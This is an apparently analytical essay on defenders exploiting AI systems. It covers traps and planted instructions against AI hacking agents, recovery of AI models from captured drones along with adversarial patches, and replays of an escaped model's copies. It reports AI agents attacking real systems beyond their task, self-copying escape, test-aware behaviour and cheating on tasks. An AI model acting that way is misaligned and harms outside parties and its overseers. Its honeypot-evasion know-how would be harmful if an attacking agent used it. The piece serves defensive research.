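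People affected by these incidents usually have much less evidence than any of these investigators had. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also taken unintended actions on government websites. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder through an online form, leaving the name and contact fields blank. Other agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The police had only a few lines of text, and nothing in them identified the sender as an AI. After these disclosures, the US government required AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents. Prompt notice would at least tell victims whose model was involved, which Hugging Face did not learn for a week.

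## Traps for AI hackers whose model is unknown

Hugging Face's defenders did not know which model was attacking them, but they controlled much of what it read. An AI intruder learns about a network from file names, logs, web pages and error messages, which all become input to its model. Defenders can plant text in any of these. Security teams have long set similar traps for human intruders, using *honeypots* (decoy machines that no honest user has a reason to visit) and decoy passwords that raise an alarm when someone tries them. Against an AI, they can also plant false information or instructions that the model might act on.

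A trap like this is close to a blind attack, because the defenders usually have to set it before they know an attack is coming and can test it only on surrogate models.

### Planted instructions

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes an early defense of this kind, called Mantis. It adds an easily hacked decoy service to the machine it protects. When an agent breaks into the decoy, the reply includes an instruction that the agent's model reads but a person would not see on the screen. One version sends the agent into a *tarpit*, a fake file system whose folders never end. Another gets the agent to run a command that gives the defenders control of the attacker's machine, which would raise legal problems outside a laboratory.

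The researchers tested Mantis against three publicly available hacking agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose three very easy practice machines because their best agent failed every time on two harder ones, even without a defense. On the easy machines, the agents reached the secret file in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in less than 3% of runs with it. The researchers counted the defense as successful only if the agent didn't reach the file and either stayed in the tarpit until its time ran out or gave up control of its machine, which happened in about 95% of runs. Most of the defense's failures came from agents that couldn't break into the decoy, moved on to the real service and so never read the instruction.

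Mantis is meant for defenders who don't know the attacker's model, so its instructions are not tailored to any one model. But Pasquini and colleagues found the best wording by experiment. Congratulating the agent on nearly finishing worked better than telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. They don't describe keeping any model aside for a final test, so the 95% success rate applies to models that defenders can practice on.

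### Practice on one model, test on others

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) refined their traps on GPT-4o and then tested them on three other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. However, they had already observed some of those three while looking for general weaknesses.

Most of the traps contain false information and no instructions. A log entry might falsely list all known flaws as repaired, or a file might refer the agent to a second file for a password, the second to a third, and the third back to the first. In a separate experiment with 20 trials, an agent consistently followed a chain of 250 nested folders with enticing names to the bottom.

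On average, the traps worked 55% of the time on GPT-4o, 62% on Llama, 64% on Gemini and 68% on Claude. They didn't become less effective when transferred between models, unlike the cyclic adversary when it moved from KataGo to other Go programs. But success was easier to achieve with the traps. The researchers made sure that the agent read each one, and most traps counted as successful if another language model judged that the false information had ended up in the agent's notes, even though the agent could still break in.

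The researchers tested complete attacks only with GPT-4o, the model they had practiced on. They planted ten traps on each of 11 practice machines, and the agent never got in during three runs per machine. It had also failed to get into four of the machines without the traps. The work shows that traps transfer to other models and that traps can stop an attack, but it doesn't show that they can stop a complete attack by a model the researchers hadn't practiced on.

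Adding explicit instructions to the traps usually made them less effective, because the model or its provider detected the manipulation. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expected false information to remain useful longer, since an agent has no simple way to tell a false log entry from a true one.

### Tests on current models

In July 2026 Tracebit, which sells decoys, tried to stop attacking agents with short texts on subjects that trigger a model's safety rules (*Context Bombs*, 2026). An agent that finds one inside a decoy password may refuse to continue, or its provider may cut it off. Tracebit ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 152 times in an imitation of a company's cloud account. With the texts in place, the share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator control fell from 57% to 5% overall, and from 93% to zero for Opus 4.8.

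Tracebit needed many trials to get these results. It screened candidate texts on agents in a small simulated network, discarded most of them and moved the rest to the full test. Texts that stopped a model in a short conversation mostly failed during an attack, when they were a tiny part of what the model had read. The subject also had to suit the model. Text about dangerous biology stopped the Western models, while the Chinese models, run by Chinese providers, stopped at topics that are politically sensitive in China. Defenders who don't know which model an attacker is using could plant both kinds of text. Both may fail on a model stripped of its safety rules, which Tracebit has not tested, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

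In October the company tested nine traps that mostly mislead or delay an agent, and this time it left refusals out of the count. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 runs of up to two hours each, using seven models. A run succeeded if the agent achieved at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data. Agents succeeded in 70 of 71 runs with only ordinary decoys, compared with 13 of 70 with all nine traps.

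| Models | Successful runs with ordinary decoys | Successful runs with all nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GLM, Opus and Astra | 31 of 31 | 13 of 30 |

Eight of the last 13 successes came from OpenAI's Astra, which had only ten runs. The traps still halved the number of objectives Astra completed and lengthened its average run from 9 minutes to 81, which could give defenders time to respond to the alarm. But Tracebit says that more capable models are generally harder to deceive, so the traps are least dependable against an intruder stronger than any model the defenders could practice on.

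Other traps target the scaffold, the software around the model. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* reports tests by the security company NebuSec on ARTEX, a tool that runs several AI agents in parallel against a chosen target. NebuSec built decoys containing files that run the defenders' code when ARTEX handles them during normal work. This succeeded in 18 of 18 attempts when ARTEX used a DeepSeek model and in 15 of 18 when it used GPT-5.6 Sol. Planting direct instructions for the model failed all eight times. In some runs, one agent recorded a warning about a dangerous file and another opened it anyway, because ARTEX does not pass such warnings on in real time. NebuSec was able to practice on the exact version of ARTEX, and access to the scaffold mattered more here than knowing the model.

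### Why a stranger may fall for the same trap

Defenders can practice for an unknown intruder partly because many intruders use models that anyone can get. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes an attacker whose software launched agents on Claude or Qwen and also had a connection to DeepSeek. Defenders who practice on a public model may be using the same model as such an attacker, in a different scaffold. In the Hugging Face intrusion, however, most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

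Models from different companies also learned hacking from much of the same public material, such as exercises and write-ups of famous vulnerabilities. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that agents preferred these textbook cases, so a decoy that looks like one tends to attract them whatever model they run on. All language models receive instructions and other text in the same stream. *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that this may make it impossible to ever fully prevent planted text from influencing them.

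Some traps would work on any intruder that has to explore an unfamiliar network. A decoy password can look exactly like a real one, and an intruder may have to try it to find out. In *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, told Kantrowitz that expert human hackers took his company's decoys 37% of the time and AI attackers 92%. Horizon3 sponsored the interview, so the figures deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, the decoys work partly because the intruder lacks information, as a smarter model also would at first, but mostly because of habits that a different model might not have. An endless folder tree relies almost entirely on such a habit, since a person would soon give up on it.

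Defenders may also be able to identify the model during the attack. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that require a visitor to write something, such as a note explaining a change, before giving the visitor fake passwords. A classifier compares the wording with samples from known models, and the decoy also asks the agent to name its model. Combining the classifier's result with any name the agent gave identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Writing style still provided evidence when the researchers told agents to give a false name. Another set of probes picked the right scaffold out of four 92% of the time.

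With this information, Hugging Face might have known which public model to practice on, at least for the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The writing-style classifier could have misled the company about the unreleased model, because it returns the closest model on its list even if the real one is not there.

### Attackers who rehearse

Many of these traps are public. The code for Mantis and for the traps in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* is free to download, and Tracebit has published its July texts. An attacker can install them on a private machine, run an agent against them and see which ones it falls for. The attacker then has a fixed target, can reset it and can easily repeat trials, while the defenders still can't do any of this with the attacker's agent.

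Even a list of warning signs can help agents spot honeypots a great deal more often. *Rouxii* (2026) compared agents that used the same models and workflow but different instructions. Agents given typical clues correctly identified widely used honeypots 97% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. Honeypots that defenders build themselves would presumably be harder to spot.

Avoiding false information is harder because an agent that distrusts everything can't make progress. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues prepared GPT-4o in several ways to resist their traps, then tested it on reworded versions of traps from the same collection. The table shows how often the traps still worked and how often the agent wrongly rejected harmless material.

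| Attacker's preparation | Traps that still worked | Harmless material rejected |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84% | not measured |
| excerpts from the paper on the defense | 78% | 9% |
| examples of similar traps | 74% | 8% |
| instructions to avoid the traps | 1% | 94% |
| further training on 2,000 examples | 11% | 49% |
| majority vote of several detectors | 14% | 25% |

The agent that avoided nearly every trap also rejected nearly everything else. The majority vote is a more practical compromise for an attacker. The researchers calculate that an agent using it would still fall for at least one of ten traps 78% of the time, but they treat the traps as independent, and traps that rely on the same habit tend to fail together. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Astra's results suggest that a stronger one can be skeptical of false leads and still find the real ones.

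A trap that fails may alert the agent to the defense. A careful agent that finds a hidden message addressed to an AI can infer that someone expected an AI, then leave or look for other traps. In practice, agents often notice a trap and continue. Antani says the models remarked about 90% of the time that something looked like a decoy, and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites similar findings by Prinos and colleagues. But continuing after noticing a trap is also a habit that a developer could train away.

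Defenders can also exploit an agent's suspicion. One of Tracebit's October traps was a fake security report that labeled the real targets as decoys. When this report was the only trap, successful runs by Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40, and some agents avoided targets they could have broken into. The same trap would presumably help an attacker who had learned to do the opposite of what such reports recommend.

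### Catches on the open internet

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set out to find AI hackers among ordinary internet attacks. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers with planted questions and instructions that a simple script could not follow. A visitor that followed them was probably either a person or a language model, so the researchers also measured its response time to tell which. They had tested their own agents, which ran on GPT-4o and typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

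In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, and eight visitors responded to the planted text. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands and may have been a person. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* listed 16.6 million interactions, 14 possible AI agents and three that had passed both tests. These counts can't show how often the trap works, because an agent that ignores the planted text looks like an ordinary script. If newer models resist such text better, the count could stay low while the number of AI attackers grows. The honeypot was built to detect agents, and nobody tested whether it would have protected a real system.

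NebuSec has the clearest documented success against live AI attackers. It put decoys on its public website on November 15, 2026, and on November 30 it observed visits from ARTEX and another attack tool it could not name. @IT reports that the defenders' code ran in five verified sessions, two from ARTEX and three from the unnamed tool. Those three sessions suggest that the traps can transfer to a tool the defenders had not identified. In all five sessions, the code ran with the agent's ordinary permissions, whereas in the laboratory it had gained full control of the software container in which ARTEX runs.

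The report does not identify the people behind the visits or show that they meant harm. Some may have been testing a security company's website out of curiosity. None of these accounts describes a trap that stopped a serious intrusion by an AI.

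## Captured drones with AI on board

A drone that picks its own target has to carry its model on board, whereas an AI hacker's model can run on servers far from the network it attacks. If the drone comes down without exploding, the other side may get a copy of the model. This has happened repeatedly in Ukraine since 2025.

The AI in these drones is modest. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law builds autonomous drones for Ukraine, says in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that it is very different from the AI in data centers. It recognizes objects in camera images and steers toward them. On his company's drone, it takes over for the last 500 meters. Image recognizers of this general type were among the first AIs that researchers learned to fool, so a captured drone should be a good place to look for exploits.

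### What Ukraine has recovered

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence first spotted it at an event in Kazan in September 2024. The agency described its parts in June 2025. Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) reports that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, using a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for running AI. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, it probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. This would make it less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam.

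The same computer has since turned up in other weapons. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) describes one in a Shahed that Ukrainian forces had shot down, and *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) describes another in the S-71M cruise missile.

The most revealing captures were of the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. On July 6, 2026, one killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, says that the drone had a camera but no antenna for contacting an operator. Its computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view the stored terrain images and examine code that showed which kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack. Other Molniyas failed to explode and stayed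 largely intact.

| Weapon | Ukrainian findings published | What examiners found |
|---|---|---|
| V2U | June 2025 | Jetson Orin, one satellite navigation module, modem with a Ukrainian SIM card |
| Shahed-136, MS series | June 2025 | Jetson Orin, infrared camera |
| Molniya | August 2026 | Jetson Orin, camera, no antenna, readable terrain images and target list |
| S-71M missile | August 2026 | Jetson Orin |

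Jamming can't cut the radio link of a drone that flies without one, but such a drone has to store everything it needs to recognize a target. If it lands intact, the enemy can therefore get a copy of the model. These accounts describe people reading the drone's code and images, but none describes anyone running the model on new pictures, which a search for exploits would require.

### From wreckage to a working copy

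The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* describes researchers under Ukraine's Defense Ministry who take recovered weapons apart. They document each drone, dismantle it, trace its components to their manufacturers and work out what each part does. To turn the wreck into a held copy, they would also have to do the following:

1. Copy the contents of the computer's memory.
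2. Find the model, along with the software that prepares camera pictures for it and turns its answers into steering commands.
3. Run all of this on the same kind of computer, with pictures of their own choosing.

The third step may be the cheapest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* gives a starting price of $249 for the Jetson Orin. Unless the software works only on its original chip, defenders could copy it from a single intact wreck onto as many test computers as they like.

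The earlier steps can fail if a crash damages the memory, although specialists can sometimes remove the chips and read them directly. Baibussinov, Abitova and Yesbergenov combined this technique with other recovery methods in research on 43 drone storage devices. Encryption is a bigger obstacle. Матюшенко's *Що бачить російський дрон. Українська РЕБ-майстерня зчитує коди російських БпЛА* describes a Ukrainian workshop that reads the code of captured drones. When the data is encrypted, its specialists open the circuit board, look for contacts they can read from, and sometimes guess a password. Good encryption with a good password would probably stop them, and the Molniya's builders could have added it.

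Some drones don't carry the model that finds their targets. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes attacks with drones from the Russian company ZALA Aero, in which a reconnaissance drone finds the target and a ground station sends the target's coordinates and pictures to the attacking drone. Anyone who recovers the attacking drone may learn little about how the system finds targets.

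A wreck also contains the terrain images and target list for its own flight, and the next flight may use different ones. The drone itself may also differ from the rest of the fleet. The Defense Ministry's researchers sometimes find the letters "E" or "EE" on a tail fin, which they believe mark an experiment. CSIS reports that intercepted V2Us had no parts for operator control, while Ukrainian intelligence had found a modem and SIM card. UNITED24 Media's *Russia integrates Chinese mesh modems into V2U strike drones* describes a later version that exchanges signals through a network of drones. Russia may have built several versions, so defenders who studied only one could prepare for the wrong drone.

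### On the bench, in simulation and in flight

Defenders who have a working copy of the drone's model could try to hide a propane tank from it by covering the tank with a printed pattern, called an *adversarial patch*. On a test bench, they can read the model's score for "propane tank" on any picture. If they also have the weights, they can use the score's gradient to design a pattern that lowers the score.

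But they can't edit the pictures inside an enemy drone's camera. They control only the tank, which the camera will see from unknown distances and angles. They therefore look for a pattern d that gives a low average score over many different views:

[f(v₁(d)) + f(v₂(d)) + … + f(vₙ(d))] / n,

where each v(d) is a picture of the covered tank from a different position or in different light.

Even a pattern that does well on this measure can fail against a moving drone. At the V2U's cruising speed of 60 km/h, the last 100 meters take six seconds. A model that processes ten pictures per second has 60 chances to detect the tank in that time. If the pictures are independent, a pattern that works in 95% of them has a 0.95^60, or about 5%, chance of hiding the tank in all 60. The true chance is probably higher because neighboring pictures look alike, and the software may also need several detections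 before it acts. But a 95% success rate on the bench is by itself a poor predictor of whether the tank survives.

A simulator can test a drone's whole approach to its target, since each steering command changes the camera's next image. It can also show where the drone goes when its software is fooled. According to Tom's Hardware, the Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It missed the target its software had chosen but killed three people. A pattern that hides a tank could similarly send a drone into a nearby house.

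The final test is to put the recovered computer into a similar aircraft without explosives and fly it at a real tank. This can reveal problems missing from the simulator, such as glare, dirt on the lens, or a printer that can't reproduce the right colors. A pattern designed for an ordinary camera may not work on an infrared camera like the one in the Shahed. But flight tests are slow. The Fourth Law's staff fly their drones every day, but even at 20 flights a day they would need about 137 years to match the million games the adversary played against KataGo.

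### How SABER would measure access

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a program for this problem. Its *SABER* says that researchers have usually tested attacks on AI in simulations or controlled physical settings, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The program is to build a *red team*, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, and test it on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years.

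DARPA's plan comes close to directly testing how much access helps attackers. The agency will try white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). "Hidden-box" appears in the answer to a question about "no box", so it presumably means something like a blind attack. Each field event will last at least seven days. The red team will get general information about its target beforehand and may get a surrogate to practice on. DARPA will count the computing power the team uses, and the team will also have to consider several sensors at once.

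If the red team does nearly as well with hidden-box access as with white-box access, capturing drones matters less than it seems to. The FAQ was written for prospective contractors, so it describes plans and reports no findings. Even white-box results from SABER may overstate what Ukraine can do with captured drones, because a red team that gets the model from its own government doesn't have to recover it from a burned circuit board.

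### No known exploit from a captured drone

No public report describes a countermeasure that relies on a flaw found in a captured drone's AI. The known defenses work in other ways. Ukraine jams navigation signals and hangs nets, and Militarnyi's *‘Dronefall’ has reached the latest Russian V2U drones* reports that Ukraine has brought down V2Us with interceptor drones, which work whether or not the V2U's image recognition has a flaw.

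The closest candidate for an exploit found through a captured drone is in Zaporizhzhia, where defenders have set up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Investigators knew from the recovered code that Molniya drones look for such tanks, so the defenders may have learned from the capture what to cover. That would only require knowing the target list, not finding a flaw in the model. Nobody has published evidence that the sheets work or that anyone first tested them on a recovered copy of the model.

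Russia has tried something similar on its trucks. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reports that Russian forces painted vehicles with black-and-white stripes in 2026, while Ukraine was attacking supply roads with drones, including the American-made Hornet. Two experts on autonomous systems told RFE/RL that the stripes could work, because a recognizer may do badly on vehicles unlike those in its training pictures. Ukrainian analysts cited in УНИАН's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* consider the paint practically useless. They point out that navies used such stripes in the First World War to mislead people using optical rangefinders, and that machine vision works differently.

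The historical point is weak, since a pattern can confuse a machine for reasons unrelated to rangefinders. But the two experts are reasoning from how recognizers work in general and have no results from the Hornet's. Anyone with a working Hornet could test the stripes by pointing it at a striped truck. There is no sign that Russia did this before painting, so the stripes look more like a blind attack than an exploit developed on a captured copy.

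Armies have good reason to hide an exploit that works, so the lack of public reports is only moderate evidence that none exists. An exploit that required paint or sheeting on thousands of objects would be hard to hide, because photographs would spread quickly, as they did with the striped trucks. A small device or a pattern at a few important sites could stay secret for much longer.

### Exploits against updates

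The Defense Ministry's researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three months. At that rate, Russia could modify them one to three more times before the countermeasure is ready.

This doesn't mean that every exploit would arrive too late, because many changes leave the AI alone. A new modem doesn't repair a flaw in image recognition. Suppose that changes which ruin the exploit come at random, once every M months on average, and that the exploit takes D months to prepare. The chance that it still works when it is ready is then

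e^(−D/M).

| Months to prepare | Average months between changes that ruin the exploit | Chance that it still works when ready |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 (every modification) | 14% |
| 5 | 12.5 (one modification in five) | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 (every modification) | 82% |

In this model, an exploit that still works when it is ready lasts another M months on average. The last row could describe a team that already has the drone's AI model running and only needs a new pattern to print. Most of the delay might then come from the first capture of a new type of drone, and later exploits might follow much faster.

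Software can also change faster than hardware. CSIS describes Mushtra-E, a Russian system for retraining the recognition models of military drones, which has a version for units in the field. CSIS does not link it to the V2U or the Molniya, but an army that used it with such drones could respond to a new paint pattern without waiting for the factory. Todd Humphreys, one of the experts who spoke to RFE/RL, expects a cycle in which one side retrains on thousands of pictures of the new paint and the other then changes the paint. KataGo's developers needed about half a year of retraining to stop the original attack, though they had less urgency than an army at war.

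An army can only retrain against an exploit it has noticed. A Molniya without an antenna can't transmit evidence that it misidentified a covered tank, and from a distance the miss may look like an ordinary failure. The newer drones that send back video would reveal the exploit sooner. Autonomy might therefore help the defenders in two ways, by leaving them a copy of the model and by keeping its owner from seeing why it failed.

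Like the researchers who attacked KataGo, Ukraine's defenders can study new versions of the system they are trying to beat, but they get them as fallen drones. A jet-powered Geran-3, a Russian development of the Shahed, ran out of fuel and landed intact in sand in 2025. Its engine, camera and modem gave researchers evidence, months in advance, of the drones that struck Kyiv daily the following summer, but they couldn't tell from one aircraft whether Russia would build thousands more. They also say they lack the equipment, money and specialists to study everything that lands.

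## An escaped model whose developer still holds the weights

Ukraine's researchers have to wait for a drone to come down before they can study its AI. An AI company would be better placed if one of its own models escaped. Suppose a model working as an agent on the company's servers copies its weights to outside computers and keeps running there without permission. The company still has the same weights, so it can run its own copy and search it for exploits to use against the escaped agent.

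No such escape is publicly known. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes a laboratory test in which a model followed instructions to break into another server and copied itself there. A security expert quoted in the article knew of no case outside a laboratory. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a blog post about the Hugging Face intrusion, argues that OpenAI should have to show that no copy of its model got out, though the writer doesn't think it likely that one did.

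Hardly anyone has written about using a held copy in this way. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* comes closest, with the general point that catching a model while it tries to escape gives its developer new options. Most of the analysis here is therefore inference, based mainly on two investigations from autumn 2026 in which Anthropic and Britain's AISI replayed incidents from their own tests.

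### Which kinds of access the developer has

| Kind of access | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|
| A copy to run | yes, including the weights |
| Queries on any input | yes, without limit |
| A faithful simulator | no, only a rough one |
| Resets | yes for the copy, no for the escaped agent |
| Cheap trials | yes on the copy, no against the escaped agent |
| A fixed target | the copy stays the same, but the escaped agent may change |
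| A clear signal of success | in part |
| Secrecy | yes, if the agent can no longer get into the developer's network |

The developer has, in some ways, better access than the researchers who attacked KataGo allowed themselves. They used only the outputs of KataGo's network, while a developer can also read the copy's written reasoning and measure the activity inside it. The developer can also run many trials at once. If one replay takes ten minutes, a thousand copies running in parallel complete 144,000 replays a day and pass the million games of the KataGo attack within a week.

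A replay gives only a partial signal of success because it shows what the copy does next, not how the whole conflict ends. A copy that abandons one attack may start another an hour later. The developer also can't be certain that this work will stay secret. At OpenAI, agents regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind, so a developer would have to do the work on machines the escaped agent had never reached.

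### What a search would look like

The developer would start from the agent's records up to the escape, including its instructions, notes, reasoning and tool outputs. It would restart copies of the model from many points in these records and count how often they fail. It would then change one thing, such as an error message or a line on a web page, and count again. Any change that makes the copies fail much more often is a candidate exploit. The developer would test the candidates in situations it had not used for the search, and discard those that nobody outside the agent's own system could deliver.

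The most useful thing to find would be an input that stops the agent. Anthropic tried several on copies of Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. When the user said in a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope, 90% of the copies stopped immediately. If the copies took three more steps after reading the message, only 40% stopped. It worked better to add a single line to a tool's output stating that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet. None of the copies then uploaded the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to do it.

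Defenders can't write messages in the user's place, but whoever runs a server decides what it sends back. Anthropic tested this by replaying a case in which Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company because the company had the same name as a fictional one. When the company's system returned a notice that access was not permitted, the share of copies that acted against the company fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the copies that still acted only read data. A record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference. Without the replays, it would have been hard to guess that the model would respond to a notice about permission but not to evidence that the company was real.

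Still, these models were working on an assigned task, and permission mattered to it. A model that escaped on purpose has already ignored a much clearer prohibition. The developer would need to restart its copies from a point after the decision to escape, and may have few records from that period.

A choice that the agent nearly always makes can also be an exploit, if defenders can arrange the situation that leads to it. Anthropic's internal research model lost its assigned target when that machine shut down automatically, and then broke into outsiders' systems. When Anthropic gave copies of the model a permitted way to end the task, all of them took it within four steps of losing the target. When the offer came later in the transcript, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, only 40% took it within ten steps.

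Replays can also show whether waiting is a sensible plan. In the real incident, this model stopped when it recognized a real company, but only 5.5% of its copies stopped within ten actions of that point. Anthropic doesn't know whether the rest would have stopped later. If each copy has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about 43% will stop within 100 actions. If a few copies are inclined to stop and the others never do, the figure stays at 5.5%. A developer could find out which is true by running the replays longer.

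A third possibility is a false belief that the model readily forms and that makes it fail. The internal research model wrongly decided that the internet was a replica, and its copies reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. That belief is easy to induce but harmful to defenders. Copies never stopped attacking when Anthropic began their reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated, and always stopped when the statement was that the situation was real. A defender would want to encourage the sort of error seen at Hugging Face, where some agents mistook a lockout for maintenance and waited.

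Asking the copy what it would do is a poor way to predict what it will do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers, examines an incident at AISI in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a volunteer's GitHub project. The researchers edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding facts that showed the volunteer was a real person with no part in the test. Once they had added about four such facts, the copies usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet even with 16 facts, the copies attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

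Measuring a model's internal activity might reveal things that its answers and actions don't. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. The tool could still guide a search for exploits, since an input that changes the description but not yet the behavior may be worth refining.

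### How the escaped agent would come to differ

The escaped agent and the developer's copy start with the same weights. Goedecke argues in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* that the copy would tend to think the same way, though it wouldn't remember escaping. After the escape, the agent gathers experience that the copy lacks. Agents on long tasks also periodically replace their history with a summary, and Anthropic's results show that this can matter a lot. Copies restarted from points along a long stretch of the Mythos 5 transcript almost never acknowledged that their actions might affect real systems. When copies were restarted just after one such summary, about 40% did, even though the weights were identical and only the model's record of its own past had changed.

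The scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions around a model, can matter even more, as OpenAI found when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's usual software. A developer knows the scaffold its model escaped from, but the model can write itself a new one within hours.

If the agent retrains itself, the developer's weights no longer match its own either. Anthropic gave the same transcripts to nine of its models and measured how often each declined to take the next harmful step. Opus 5 declined every time on the Mythos 5 transcript and almost never on the internal research model's. Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% and 75% of the time, respectively. These models come from one company and had similar training, yet their behavior on one transcript is a poor guide to how they behave on another. In a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus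 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. If the agent trained a new successor instead, the developer's weights would be an even poorer stand-in.

Several instances may also act together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, warns in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that an out-of-control swarm of models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. Anthropic's and AISI's replays each followed a single agent. Anthropic's simulated Hugging Face attack included a message board, but the notes on it were already there when the model arrived. A developer can run a thousand copies that write to one another, but small differences at the start could lead them to make quite different plans from the escaped group's.

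The open world can't be copied the way a Go board can. In both investigations, a language model invented the replies that websites and servers would have given. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays because it noticed the simulation too often. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, Astra stated in 89% of runs that someone had fabricated its tool results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Better simulators would help, but not completely, because a model can suspect a simulation even on the real internet, as Anthropic's internal research model did after getting a fast reply.

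### A copy that suspects a test

Security analysts run suspicious programs inside virtual machines, which imitate a computer in software, and some malware hides its harmful behavior when it detects one. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that a rogue model could do the same. Because a model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), even millions of replays of the developer's copy might show only how the model behaves during tests.

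A model may attack more readily if it thinks its victims are simulated, because nobody would be hurt, but less readily if it thinks someone is testing its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured these two suspicions separately in their 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2%. When the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its conduct 45% of the time.

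Anthropic's later models behaved far better. Opus 5 tried to deliver the code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion. The trend toward suspicion has continued. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of this kind.

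Anthropic has looked inside its models for suspicion of being tested, including suspicion they don't write down. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the company's figures from November. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a developer can't correct its results for the effect.

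In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's public models a task they could cheat on. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it tested just one very obvious hint in one environment. If the result is right, sensitivity to such a hint appeared between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

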